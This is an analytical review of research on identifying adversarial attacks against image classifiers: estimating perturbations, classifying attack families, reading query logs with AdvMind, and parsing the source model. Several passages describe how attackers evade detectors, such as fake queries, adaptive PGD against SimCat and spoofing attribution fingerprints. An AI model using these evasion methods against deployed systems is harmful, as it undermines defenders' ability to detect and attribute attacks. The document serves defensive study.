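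The residual differs from the true perturbation. For DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, the classifier is more accurate with the residual (75.3%) than with the true perturbation (64.0%). The residual can't hold any extra information, because REDRL computes it from the altered image, which the classifier also received in the test with the true perturbation. The most likely explanation is the attack loss, which trains the reconstructor to leave in the residual whatever makes attacks easy to tell apart. Some of the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

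A reconstruction can help identify an attack without fully undoing it. After PGD, ResNet50 labelled only 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly. Reconstructing the pictures raised this to 37.8%, far below the 65.1% for unaltered pictures, but REDRL still recognised 99.9% of the PGD images.

Nicholson and Emanuele used a much simpler estimator, the ordinary JPEG format. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, then rounds the amounts, usually most roughly for the fine patterns. An adversarial perturbation consists largely of fine detail, so much of it should disappear. The method has three steps:

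1. Save the altered image as a JPEG and open it again.
2. Subtract the result from the altered image, which leaves what the compression removed.
3. Train a classifier on these differences, which Nicholson and Emanuele call fingerprints.

The fingerprint also contains fine detail from the photograph itself, such as grass or hair, but it still raised accuracy over the 17 classes from 54.84% to 85.05%. A much lower compression quality setting only reduced accuracy to 84.49%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A defender doesn't have to train the estimator or know which attacks to expect, although the classifier still has to learn each attack from examples.

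Other standard methods did much worse. Nicholson and Emanuele tried compressed sensing, which keeps a random sample of the pixels and fills in the rest by assuming that a picture is made of a few simple patterns. Its fingerprints gave 55.39%, about the same as the altered images themselves, probably because compressed sensing loses too much of the real picture along with the perturbation.

JPEG fingerprints also work less well on small perturbations, particularly those from L2 PGD. Nicholson and Emanuele first tested L2 PGD with ε at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, then made the test harder by adding classes at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which left several classes only 0.05 apart. Accuracy fell to 72.11% with JPEG fingerprints but was still 97.18% with the true perturbation.

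This drop is less serious for Wang and colleagues' proposal than it looks. The test counts labeling an "L2 PGD at 0.3" attack as "L2 PGD at 0.25" as an error, just like labeling it "Square", even though PGD is gradient-based at every ε.

The third estimator, by Ambati and colleagues, resembles REDRL but uses a different kind of reconstructor. The altered image passes through five modules, each with two parallel parts. A convolutional part detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and an attention part compares patches from all over the image. The two parts exchange information after each module, and the last module produces a cleaned-up picture. Subtracting this picture from the altered image gives what Ambati and colleagues call a signature. A classifier then identifies the attack from the signature and the altered image together.

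They trained the extractor first, on pairs of altered and original images, and then trained the whole system to identify attacks. Their dataset has 13 attacks on ImageNet photographs, each computed on three networks. By their counts, about 31,000 images were for testing. The system identified the right attack 80.14% of the time and the right attack family 84.72%.

Removing one component at a time shows which parts mattered. With only the convolutional part of each module, accuracy at naming attacks was 78.66%, and with only the attention part it was 73.61%. Training the extractor first added about one percentage point. Without the extractor, the classifier named 73.20% of attacks correctly. Accuracy fell to 67.55% when a classical noise filter replaced the extractor, so using a poor estimate can be worse than using none.

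The extractor made almost no difference to naming attack families, which is all the proposal needs. The same classifier reached 84.21% on images alone, half a percentage point lower than with the extractor.

The signatures are also rough. Ambati and colleagues measure how well the extractor recovers the original picture with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of reconstruction error. Their best value, 31.55 decibels, corresponds to a typical error of about 7 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. The L∞ perturbations in the dataset have bounds between 1 and 16, presumably on the same scale, so the error is often as large as the perturbation. The classifier works even though the signatures contain visible traces of the photographed object, which Ambati and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of extracting such faint changes.

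Gong and colleagues studied what makes an estimate good. Their method, CDD-RED, mainly recovers the perturbation, and they judge it mostly on that rather than on how well it identifies attacks. They first trained an ordinary denoising network to match the original pixels. Its images were close to the originals, but a classifier gave them the original's label only 42.80% of the time. CDD-RED adds a penalty for wrong labels, much like REDRL's label loss. Its average pixel error was larger (13.04 compared with 9.32), but the labels agreed 85.71% of the time.

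Under the second part of the penalty, the estimated perturbation, when added to the true original, should make the classifier give the same wrong label as the real attack. It did so 80.43% of the time, compared with 71.97% for the ordinary network. This helps a defender who wants to study what an attack does to the target model. For identifying the attack, REDRL's results on Tiny ImageNet suggest that a less faithful estimate is sometimes enough.

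### Telling the three families apart

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are the most direct test of the proposal's first step, because they include all three kinds of access. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with one target model for each: a VGG-16 network that labels 93.34% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a ResNet18 that manages 68.64% on Tiny ImageNet. They didn't estimate perturbations, and trained another VGG-16 network to identify attacks directly from the altered images. They ran four tests:

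- **A:** three L2 attacks, one from each family: C&W, ZOO and Boundary.
- **B:** three L∞ attacks, one from each family: PGD, Square and HopSkipJump.
- **C:** all six attacks, sorted into three families of two.
- **D:** the same six attacks, named individually.

The experiment used only photographs on which every attack tested fooled the target model. This is a sensible control, because every class then contains versions of the same photographs and the network can't use the subject of a picture as a clue. But it leaves out pictures on which only some of the attacks work, and a defender would meet those too.

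Wang and colleagues report high accuracy in the first three tests on both collections, and call the results of the fourth "not bad". When they added unaltered images as another class, accuracy stayed high in every test except A. They explain that an L2 bound limits the total change, so the altered images in test A are closer to the originals.

Wang and colleagues also repeated tests A and B on CIFAR-10 with tighter bounds, down to 0.6 for L2 and 0.01 for L∞. Accuracy remained high but fell as the bounds shrank. They attribute the fall to having fewer successful adversarial examples to train on. This may be part of the reason, but Nicholson and Emanuele had similar numbers of images at every ε and still found small perturbations harder to identify. Ambati and colleagues likewise recognised 94.5% of FGSM images when ε was 16 but only 74.9% when it was 2.

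Wang and colleagues also tried AutoAttack as the gradient-based attack in tests A and B on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 97.40% under the L∞ norm, or about one error in 38 images, but 83.40% under L2, or about one in six. This gap seems to contradict their conclusion that accuracy is consistent whichever attacks are involved.

Wang and colleagues' results are better than one would expect from Souri and colleagues' 57.5%, which also came from CIFAR-10 images alone, but Wang and colleagues had an easier task. They computed every perturbation on a single target model and used one bound per norm in the main tests, while Souri and colleagues used four networks and several settings. The attacks in tests A and B also work very differently from one another, whereas Souri and colleagues included two versions of C&W. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's source model or settings faces a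 task closer to Souri and colleagues'.

It is also unclear whether the network learned anything common to a family. In tests A and B, each family contains a single attack, so "score-based" is just another name for ZOO or Square. Test C has two attacks per family, but the network trained on both, so it could have learned six separate patterns and assigned them to three labels. Test D shows that the patterns within a family differ. So does a comparison of ZOO with estimated-gradient C&W, which a network told apart 97.62% of the time although both need only scores.

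A better test would be to train the network on the attacks in A and have it classify the attacks in B by family. If it succeeded, attacks in the same family would have to share some trace that remains when the algorithm and norm change. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

A defender would also need a very low rate of false alarms. On Tiny ImageNet, REDRL recognised 99.7% of unaltered images as unaltered. If a service with the same error rate received 100,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, it would wrongly attribute about 300 of the 99,900 unaltered images to an attack, or three for every adversarial image.

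### Attacks and source models missing from the training data

Ambati and colleagues tested their system on unfamiliar attacks. They divided their 13 attacks into two groups, retrained the system on images from one, and tested whether it could identify the attack family of images from the other. Accuracy fell to 57.2%, from 84.72% when the training data included every attack. With three families, random guessing would give 33%.

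But 33% may be too low a baseline, because the families are not equally common. Six of the 13 attacks are gradient-based, going by the paper's description, so a program that always answered "gradient-based" would be right 46% of the time on the full dataset. That share could be higher or lower among the held-out attacks. The 57.2% accuracy suggests that some family traces may carry over to new attacks, but it's far too low for a defender to choose a countermeasure based on one image.

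The system handled unfamiliar source models better. Ambati and colleagues trained it on perturbations computed on ResNet50, and it correctly identified the attack for 75.41% of test perturbations from the same network, 73.56% of those from DenseNet121 and 69.76% of those from InceptionV3.

Estimating the perturbation seems to help most when the source model changes. After training on perturbations from DenseNet121, the full system lost 4 to 7 points when tested on those from the other two source models. A plain classifier working on the images lost 18 to 20 points, possibly because it relied more on details specific to one source model.

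Other researchers mostly left unfamiliar attacks for later. Dotter and colleagues' network had no class for unknown attacks, so it assigned every attack to one of its known classes. They write that nobody can train a system on every possible adversarial input, and recommend adding a class for unknown attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest training a classifier to give low confidence in every class when an input doesn't belong to any of them. "Unknown" would be more useful to a defender than a confident wrong name, because it wouldn't prompt a change to the model.

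Estimators can work on attacks they weren't trained on, even where classifiers fail. Gong and colleagues trained CDD-RED on PGD, FGSM and C&W, then tested it on other attacks. On AutoAttack, the estimated perturbation had the same effect on the classifier as the real one 88.39% of the time. AutoAttack is an easy case because it includes improved versions of PGD. The figure was 63.48% on an attack that makes the network's internal response resemble its response to a different picture. It was 37.50% on an attack that limits the perturbation by a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far brightness moves across the image.

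Gong and colleagues also suggest that a defender could study a new attack by estimating its perturbations, seeing how they change a classifier's outputs, and looking for the known attack with the most similar effect. This could give a first idea of how the new attack behaves, but attacks with similar effects may need different access to the model.

An attacker who knows about the estimator can make it much less reliable. Gong and colleagues gave an attacker a copy of CDD-RED and ran PGD against the classifier and estimator together, with an L∞ bound of 20/255. The reconstructed originals received the right label only 36.29% of the time, and the estimated perturbations matched the effect of the real ones 57.11% of the time. Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test whether an attacker could deliberately make an attack hard to identify. Gong and colleagues didn't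 measure this directly, because their attacker was trying to keep the classifier fooled, not to be mistaken for someone using another attack. But their result does show that good performance on ordinary attacks may not hold against an attacker who knows the method.

### What the name of an attack says about access

A method that names attacks accurately may still be of little help in working out what access the attacker had to the model, depending on which attacks the researchers included. The table below sorts the attacks in each study by what the attacker needs to read from the source model.

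| Study | Gradients | Scores | Labels only | Accuracy at naming attacks or families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues | PGD, DeepFool, two versions of C&W, patch | None | None | 94.2% on CIFAR-10, 85.5% on Tiny ImageNet |
| Dotter and colleagues | FGSM, DeepFool, C&W | None | None | 50–78% on CIFAR-10, 66–100% on MNIST |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | FGSM, two versions of PGD, universal patch | Square | None | 85.05% with JPEG fingerprints |
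| Ambati and colleagues | Six single-image attacks, two universal attacks | None | Boundary, two kinds of noise, blur, reduced contrast | 80.14% for attacks, 84.72% for families |
| Wang and colleagues | C&W, PGD, AutoAttack | ZOO, Square | Boundary, HopSkipJump | 83.40% (L2) and 97.40% (L∞) in the tests with AutoAttack |

All five attacks in Souri and colleagues' study are gradient-based, so a defender who knows that an image came from one of them already knows, without any network, that the attacker had access to gradients. The 94.2% figure measures how well the network distinguishes attacks that need the same access. The same is true of Dotter and colleagues' results, and of those from the classifier that Goebel and colleagues trained on gradient-based attacks.

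Souri and colleagues also found that attacks with the same access to a network affect it differently. For each attack, they measured how strongly the network's error depended on each of its filters, the small pattern detectors that make up its layers, and compared this with the average for ordinary images. PGD, L2 C&W and the patch attack mostly affected the last layers, DeepFool the earlier ones, and L∞ C&W nearly all of them. The attacker had the full gradients every time, so these differences come from how each attack uses them. A strong effect on the early layers would therefore give a defender a clue to which algorithm was used, but not to how much of the network the attacker could read.

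Ambati and colleagues' dataset appears to cover the attacker's access to the model better, but most of its decision-based attacks are very simple. Four of the five add random noise, turn scattered pixels black or white, blur the image or reduce its contrast. The attacker needs only the model's labels, increasing the distortion until the label changes. These distortions look nothing like an optimised perturbation, and the system recognised almost all of them. The fifth, the Boundary attack, is the only one that uses the labels to search for a small perturbation, and it overlapped the most with the other attacks.

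The Boundary attack, the only sophisticated attack that works without gradients, accounts for one thirteenth of the images. A system that mistook every Boundary image for a gradient-based attack but recognised everything else perfectly would still be right about the attacker's access 92% of the time. The overall score wouldn't reveal this failure, so a defender needs to see the errors for each attack.

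Another practical problem is that the simple distortions can occur without an attack. Customers often send in blurred, grainy and low-contrast photographs, and classifiers sometimes mislabel them. A system trained on this dataset could report a decision-based attack when the customer had only taken a poor photograph.

The dataset's family labels are uncertain. Ambati and colleagues place all four distortions in the decision-based family in their text, but in their summary table they mark both kinds of noise and the blur as gradient-based, while still describing them as black-box attacks. The text lists six gradient-based attacks and five decision-based ones, while the table lists nine and two. The table is probably wrong, since blurring an image doesn't require a gradient. The discrepancy affects how to interpret the family score, because always answering "gradient-based" would be right 46%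 of the time under the text's labels and 69% under the table's. If they trained the system on the table's labels, its 84.72% measures agreement with labels that put PGD and random noise in the same family.

Nicholson and Emanuele include one score-based attack, Square, which leaves blocks and stripes in the image. Recognising these wouldn't help with NES, another score-based attack, whose traces are probably more like PGD's. A defender who wanted to tell from the image whether the attacker had access to the model's scores would have to test on both attacks, and ideally keep one of them out of the training data.

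That leaves Wang and colleagues' study as the only one of the five with serious attacks from all three families. Even there, a label that counts as correct can misstate what access the attacker needed for a particular image. Wang and colleagues label an AutoAttack image gradient-based even when Square, the last attack in the sequence, produced it. But someone who ran Square alone could have produced the same kind of image using only the model's scores, and the correct label would then be "score-based".

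## What the type of attack proves about the information obtained

Even correctly identifying the type of attack supports a narrower conclusion than Wang and colleagues draw from it. They define each family of attacks by the attacker's access, and describe a gradient-based attack as one in which "all information of the victim model is revealed to the attacker". A defender, however, has to infer the attacker's access from the attack, and that inference goes wrong in several ways.

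### Attackers who know more than the attack needed

The type of an attack gives a lower bound on the information the attacker could read. Anyone who ran Square must have had scores from some model, but may also have had its parameters. Someone with any level of access could have produced a decision-based perturbation.

For example, Wang and colleagues ran all six attacks in their dataset on target models they had full access to, since C&W and PGD need the gradients. They therefore had the parameters even when they made the Boundary and HopSkipJump images. The identifier is correct when it classifies one of these images as "decision-based", but a defender who concluded that the attacker saw only labels would be wrong about every one of them.

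Real attackers also have reasons to use less information than they have. Some defences make a model's gradients useless for an attack without making the model much harder to fool, a problem known as gradient masking. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that gradient masking can make a defence look more robust than it is. Against such a model, an attacker who has the parameters may do better with Square than with PGD. Free software makes it easy to switch.

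A defender who treats the lower bound on the attacker's access as its full extent risks underestimating that access, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. For example, a defender who concludes from a decision-based attack that the model's parameters are safe could stop searching for a stolen copy that exists.

### Gradients from another model

A gradient-based perturbation shows only that someone could compute the gradients of some model, which may be a substitute for the target. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) notes that an attacker can run an ordinary white-box attack on a substitute.

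Knowing the type of attack doesn't tell a defender which model the attacker used. Ambati and colleagues concluded from their tests on unfamiliar source models that perturbations computed on different models contain similar traces. This similarity helps a defender identify the type of attack, but identifying the model requires other features of the perturbation.

Whether the attack succeeded is only weak evidence of what the attacker knew about the model. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *AdvMind* that perturbations computed on a substitute model do not always work on the target, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Suppose a gradient-based image makes a face-recognition lock identify a stranger as the building's manager on the first attempt. This makes it more likely that the attacker had exact gradients of the lock's own model. If the lock instead mistakes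 the stranger for a random other person, the attacker could easily have used a substitute.

### Access that the provider gives away

Many attackers use only the access that the provider sells. Pang and colleagues describe a Clarifai service that estimates whether a picture contains nudity. It returned probability scores to every customer, so a score-based attack on it would not have been evidence of a leak. Some developers also publish their models' parameters, which let an attacker compute exact gradients without a breach.

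The type of attack is informative when it requires information that the service does not return. If a service returns only labels and the defender finds a score-based perturbation, the attacker got scores either through a forgotten interface or from another model. Both possibilities are worth investigating. If the service returns scores to everyone, the attacker could have used those.

### How much the attacker learned

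An attacker can succeed without learning much about the model. Nicholson and Emanuele allowed the Square attack 10,000 queries against ResNet50, a network with roughly 25 million parameters. Square uses each response only to decide whether to keep its latest change to the image, so the attacker acts on at most 10,000 yes-or-no answers, all about slightly altered versions of a single photograph.

Pang and colleagues estimate that building a substitute for a network in practical use takes on the order of millions of queries, far more than the 1,000 used by the attacks in their own experiments. An attacker could train a substitute on the scores from those 1,000 queries, but the scores would cover one small region of the model thoroughly and the rest hardly at all.

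In a gradient-based attack, by contrast, the attacker has the whole source model before the attack begins. They therefore learn no more about that model from a long C&W attack than from a quick DeepFool attack.

Choi and colleagues tested whether a defender can recover what an attacker believed about the model. They scored each estimate on a scale where 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth. On models that were second-degree polynomials, their method recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost exactly, with scores of 0.99 or 1.00. Scores for the attacker's knowledge ranged from 0.02 to 0.34 when the model had two inputs, and from 0.64 to 0.72 when it had sixteen. On linear models, the knowledge scores never exceeded 0.40.

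The inferred attackers still reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly. On two real datasets, one about energy and one about breast cancer, they reproduced the attacks perfectly even though the estimates of the attacker's characteristics were further from the truth than the initial guess. The conditions also favored the defender, who had the original inputs and knew the mathematical form of the attacker.

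This result is more discouraging for the proposal's second step than for defence. Training against the inferred attacker improved robustness about 90% to 100% as much as training against the real one would have. At least for these simple models, a defender who can predict what the attacker will do next may not need to know what the attacker knew.

### When the identifier can be wrong

So far we have assumed that the attack was identified correctly. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of the incidents a defender sees are gradient-based, and that an identifier sorts incidents into "gradient" and "other" with 85% accuracy on both, which is close to the accuracy Ambati and colleagues report for attack families.

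Of 1,000 incidents, 100 are gradient-based, and the identifier recognises 85 of them. It also mislabels 135 of the other 900. The probability that a "gradient" verdict is correct is therefore

0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135) ≈ 0.39

The verdict is evidence of a gradient-based attack, since it raises the probability from 10% to 39%, but it's still more likely to be wrong than right. This problem often doesn't show up in laboratory scores because the classes are the same size. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the same photographs for every attack. If half of all incidents were gradient-based, the same verdict would be right 85% of the time. If only 1% were, it would be right about 5% of the time. A defender would have to estimate this share for their own service, and the identifier's accuracy doesn't help with that.

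The probability that the target model's gradients leaked is even lower. If attackers computed one in five of the true gradient-based perturbations on the target model itself, about 8% of "gradient" verdicts would come from such attacks (0.39 × 0.2).

Several images from one attacker could solve the problem, but only if the identifier's errors on them are independent. Before any verdict, the odds of a gradient-based attack are 1 to 9. With independent errors, each "gradient" verdict multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so three verdicts would bring them to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

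An identifier's errors on attacks from the same attacker are probably not independent. One attacker is likely to use the same tool with the same settings each time, and identifiers make their mistakes on particular tools and settings, such as the small bounds and L2 PGD attacks that caused trouble for JPEG fingerprints. If an attacker uses one of these, the identifier will get it wrong repeatedly.

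In an extreme case, 15% of the attackers who don't use gradients might run a tool that the identifier always mistakes for PGD, while it never makes this mistake with the other 85%. NES, which takes PGD-like steps along an estimated gradient, could plausibly be such a tool. The identifier might also always recognise 85% of gradient-based attackers and never recognise the rest. Its accuracy would still be 85% on each class, but later verdicts on an attacker would only repeat the first, so the probability would remain 39% after three images or 300.

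Real errors lie somewhere between these cases. Researchers would have to group test images by attacker and settings and measure how often errors occur together within a group to find out where. Until then, a defender would gain more from a different kind of evidence than from more images.

### What the query log adds

A provider can normally also check its record of which account sent which images and what the model returned. Score-based and decision-based attackers usually have to send a great many nearly identical images. A transfer attacker does the search on another model and may send only the finished image.

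Queries from an NES attack should be easy to tell apart from queries that use unrelated photographs. In the settings Pang and colleagues used for NES, the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, this puts each query an L2 distance of about 0.055 from the attacker's current image. The attacker then changes each value by 0.01, which moves the current image by about 0.55, and sends another batch. Two unrelated photographs whose values differ by 0.2 on average are at least 11 apart. The log of an NES attack therefore contains a chain of tight clusters, and the gaps between them are about ten times the distance from each query to its cluster's centre.

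An attacker could blur the clusters by adding more noise or taking shorter steps. Pang and colleagues argue from a theoretical bound that this would greatly increase the attack's error. Making the noise as large as the steps would raise the bound about tenfold. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual increase could be smaller.

The log and the image together can separate cases that neither could alone:

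| Verdict from the image | Queries from the account | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | One or a few | The attacker computed the perturbation elsewhere, on a substitute or on a copy of the target model |
| Gradient-based | Thousands, nearly identical | The identifier mistook an estimated gradient for an exact one, or the attacker combined a substitute with queries |
| Score-based or decision-based | Thousands, nearly identical | The attacker used the service's ordinary answers |
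| Score-based or decision-based | One or a few | The attacker queried another model or a copy of the target, or spread the queries over several accounts |

The last row is easy to overlook. If an account's only query is an image with the stripes and squares of the Square attack, the attacker did not make that image using scores the service returned to that account. The attacker may have run Square on a stolen copy of the model, which would be much more serious than the attack's name suggests.

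A provider can also check the log to see what the target model returned, instead of inferring it from a perturbation. If an account sent 12,000 queries and received ten scores each time, its owner obtained 120,000 numbers, whichever attack they ran. The log doesn't cover theft of the parameters, and it can produce false alarms, because a customer who submits consecutive frames of a video sends thousands of similar pictures, as some attackers do.

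### Inferring the attacker's aim from a sequence of queries

Pang and colleagues used query sequences to work out which wrong label an attacker wanted. Their system, AdvMind, has three steps:

1. Group the incoming queries into batches and estimate the centre of each batch, which is the image the attacker is currently working on.
2. Subtract one centre from the next to find the direction in which the attacker moved.
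3. For every possible label, compute the direction that would make the model favour that label, and compare it with the attacker's move. The provider can do this exactly because it has the model.

The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker changes them by (0.01, −0.01). If the direction for "cat" is (2, −1) and the direction for "dog" is (1, 3), the cosines are 0.95 and −0.45, so the attacker is probably targeting "cat". AdvMind turns the cosines into probabilities and combines them over successive batches until one label is likely enough.

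An attacker can add fake queries to pull the estimated centre away from the real one. A more robust version of AdvMind therefore starts from the median of the batch and limits how far any distant query can move the estimate. A third version also alters the scores it returns, keeping them close to the true values but pushing the directions for different labels towards right angles, so that each move reveals the attacker's aim more clearly.

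The experiments tested whether AdvMind could identify the attacker's target label before the attacker produced a working adversarial example. The attackers used three score-based methods (NES, ZO-signSGD and one that also estimates curvature), with ten batches of 100 queries. In the versions with fake queries, these made up half of each batch.

The basic version won about 50% of games on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and about 90% on skin-lesion photographs and faces. Fake queries reduced the first rate by around 10% and the second by around 30%. The version that also altered the scores named the right label about 75% of the time by the third batch in most settings, even with fake queries. Attackers won almost no games against this version.

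Hiding the aim also makes the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, when at least 60% of the queries were fake, AdvMind's success fell to around 10%, but the attacker's fell to about zero. Sending more queries makes the attack more successful but its aim easier to infer. As batches grew from 20 to 200 queries, the attacker's success rate rose from about 10% to 40%, and AdvMind's rose from around 70% to 100%.

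These numbers somewhat overstate how well a defender would do. Pang and colleagues stopped after ten batches because they were interested in early warning, and most attacks would not have succeeded by then. They also assumed that the attacker works alone and that the provider can easily detect that an attack is under way. Several people working together could divide the queries among their accounts. AdvMind also can't infer anything about an attacker who works on a substitute model, because that attacker sends no queries while making the perturbation.

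AdvMind infers the attacker's objective (the label the attacker wants), which isn't what the proposal needs. Every attack in the game also used scores, so the results don't show whether a provider could tell a score-based attacker from a decision-based one by their queries. They do show that a query sequence contains information about the attacker that the final image may not.

### Attackers who imitate another family

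An attacker can mislead the defender with a genuine perturbation. Someone who has stolen a copy of the model can run Square, a score-based attack, on that copy without querying the target. PGD is gradient-based, but an attacker can run it on a downloaded model without ever having had access to the target's gradients. Even if the defender identified both attacks correctly, they would still draw the wrong conclusion about what the attacker learned about the target.

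A small change of method can make attack families harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish ordinary C&W, C&W started from a random image, and the Boundary attack. It was right 88.12% of the time, compared with 96.03% when a C&W variant with estimated gradients replaced the Boundary attack. The random start probably explains much of the extra confusion, since it leaves background noise like that of the Boundary attack, even though the attacker still has exact gradients. The network had also seen all three attacks in training. A defender whose training data included only ordinary C&W would have less information to tell them apart.

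Nicholson and Emanuele did not test a harder form of imitation, in which the attacker optimises the perturbation against the identifier itself. Detectors have generally done poorly against this kind of attack. *Learning to Verify* warns that a detector may work against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes its score in the optimisation.

In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi (2021) measured how much knowing a detector can help an attacker. Their detector, SimCat, uses a ready-made network to convert each image into 2,048 numbers, then applies a linear rule to them. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 73.21%, but it caught only 39.25% of the altered images when an attacker knew the detector and tried to fool it along with the image classifier. Retraining SimCat on examples of this adaptive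 attack took about fifteen minutes and raised the figure to 71.70%. Moayeri and Feizi used PGD in both the retraining and the test, so a different adaptive attack might still evade the detector.

Their attacker wanted the detector to mistake an altered image for an unaltered one. An attacker may instead want to disguise one source as another. *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints* (2024) tested this on synthetic speech, where the task is to name the program that generated a recording. The attackers knew every program's fingerprint and tried to have each recording attributed to a different program, chosen at random. Removing the original program's fingerprint and adding the other's worked 41% of the time on one dataset and 70% on another. One version of PGD raised this to 68% and 90%, and another nearly always succeeded.

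Attackers who know less seem to do worse. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) tested a method for attributing generated images against attackers who had only publicly released material. In one test, the attackers computed changes of up to 8/255 on another model. The method still ranked an image from the right generator above one from elsewhere about 95% of the time, down from 100% before the attack. But average precision, which falls when wrong images appear among the best matches, dropped from 1.00 to 0.78, which would matter to an investigator who acts only on the best matches.

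Neither result applies directly to adversarial examples. An attacker who imitates Square also has to keep fooling the target model within the perturbation bound, which makes disguise harder. But Moayeri and Feizi's attacker managed to pursue two aims at once, so this extra condition is unlikely to rule out imitation.

An attacker with a stolen model can send thousands of unnecessary queries to look like an ordinary score-based attacker, and at Clarifai's price 10,000 of them would have cost less than $20. A long run of similar queries therefore doesn't rule out stolen parameters. An attacker who depends on the target's answers has to send the queries, and can only hide them by spreading them across accounts or over time. So an adversarial image that works on the first query is good evidence that the attacker developed it on another model or on a copy of this one.

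## Inferring which model the attack was computed on

An attacker who sends only a finished image may have computed it on a substitute model or on a copy of the target model. The defender can't tell which from the query log, so any evidence has to come from the image.

Yao and colleagues train a network to infer the design of the source model from the perturbation, a method called model parsing. Defenders know the design of their own model, so if a perturbation was computed on a model with a different design, it was not computed on the target.

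### How model parsing works

Yao and colleagues varied four attributes of an image classifier:

- architecture: ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 or VGG13
- kernel size, the width of the network's filters: 3, 5 or 7 pixels
- activation function, which each unit applies to its total input: ReLU, tanh or ELU
- weight sparsity, the share of weights the developer removes, smallest first: 0%, 37.5% or 62.5%

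This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations, with one network for each. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, Square, NES and ZO-signSGD, then trained the parser on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest.

The parser is a small convolutional network with four layers and about 150,000 parameters. Its layers feed a separate output head for each attribute, so a single pass predicts them all. A denoising network in front of the parser estimates the perturbation from the altered image. The two networks train together on a loss that adds the parser's error to the average error in the estimated perturbation.

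In the main experiment, every source model is a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-10. That leaves three attributes to infer, each with three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table gives the parser's average accuracy over the three attributes for three kinds of input. Each combination of attack and input has its own parser. The L∞ attacks have a bound of 8/255.

| Attack | From the altered image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
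|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD (L∞) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| C&W | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| ZO-signSGD | 42.5% | 61.2% | 84.9% |
| Square (L∞) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

The last column best indicates how much the perturbation reveals about the source model. In the gradient-based attacks, each value of the perturbation depends on a derivative that the attacker computes through every layer of the network, so filter width and the shape of the activation function affect the whole pattern. NES and ZO-signSGD follow noisy estimates of the same derivatives, so less of the pattern comes from the model.

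Square's perturbation depends on the model least, because two quite different networks that accept the same random squares produce the same perturbation. The low score isn't due to a smaller query budget, because Square could use 5,000 queries per image, the same maximum as NES and ZO-signSGD (500 rounds of 10). A better denoiser wouldn't help either, since even the true perturbation gives only 44.4%. So if an account's only query is a Square image, model parsing will hardly help the provider find out whether it came from a stolen copy, though such a query could be a sign of one.

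C&W is hard to parse for a different reason. The parser can infer nearly as much from its true perturbations as from those of FGSM, but they are so small that the parser does little better than guessing when it is given only the attacked image. The denoiser recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

Yao and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to parse, which is true when the parser works from the attacked image. For FGSM, accuracy rises from 60.1% at a bound of 4/255 to 90.2% at 16/255. But when the parser has the true perturbation, the PGD score falls from 96.0% to 91.3% over the same range. A larger bound makes the perturbation easier to separate from the original image, but no more informative about the model.

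Identifying the source network's full design is harder. When Yao and colleagues included all 135 networks and estimated the perturbations, the parser got the architecture right for 84.6% of PGD images, the activation function for 85.0%, the kernel size for 88.2% and the sparsity for 63.9%. It got all four right for 46.1% of the images, compared with 73.1% when given the true perturbations and 0.7% for guessing. It got all four right for 19.4% of C&W images, and for 9.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels.

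Sparsity is probably the hardest attribute because removing the smallest weights changes a network's gradients least.

A defender with a short list of suspect models could try to identify the model itself rather than its attributes. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) did this for recordings altered to fool voice recognition systems in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*. Their classifier picked the right model out of four 72.28% of the time.

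### Attacks and models the parser has not seen

These scores come from tests on new photographs, but with attacks and source models the parser had been trained on. When Yao and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another, it worked reasonably well only if both attacks belonged to the same group. The L∞ versions of PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack form one group, C&W and the L2 versions of PGD and AutoAttack form a second, and NES and ZO-signSGD form a third.

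L∞ PGD and L2 PGD both need exact gradients, yet a parser trained on one does poorly on the other. The norm therefore matters as well as the attacker's access, and knowing only the attack's family isn't enough to choose the right parser for this step. Training on a mixture of four attacks improved the results on everything except Square.

The parser is also less accurate when the bound differs from the one in its training data, and its accuracy falls further as the difference grows. Other settings matter less. Accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 95.1% when the number of PGD steps varied from 10 to 80 in training, testing or both.

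A new architecture is a bigger problem. Accuracy fell quickly when Yao and colleagues trained the parser on perturbations from one architecture and tested it on those from another, even though the training data covered the same kernel sizes, activation functions and sparsity levels. They recommend training on more architectures. But an attacker can choose from a vast number of published networks, and if the right one wasn't in the training data, the parser will still output one that was.

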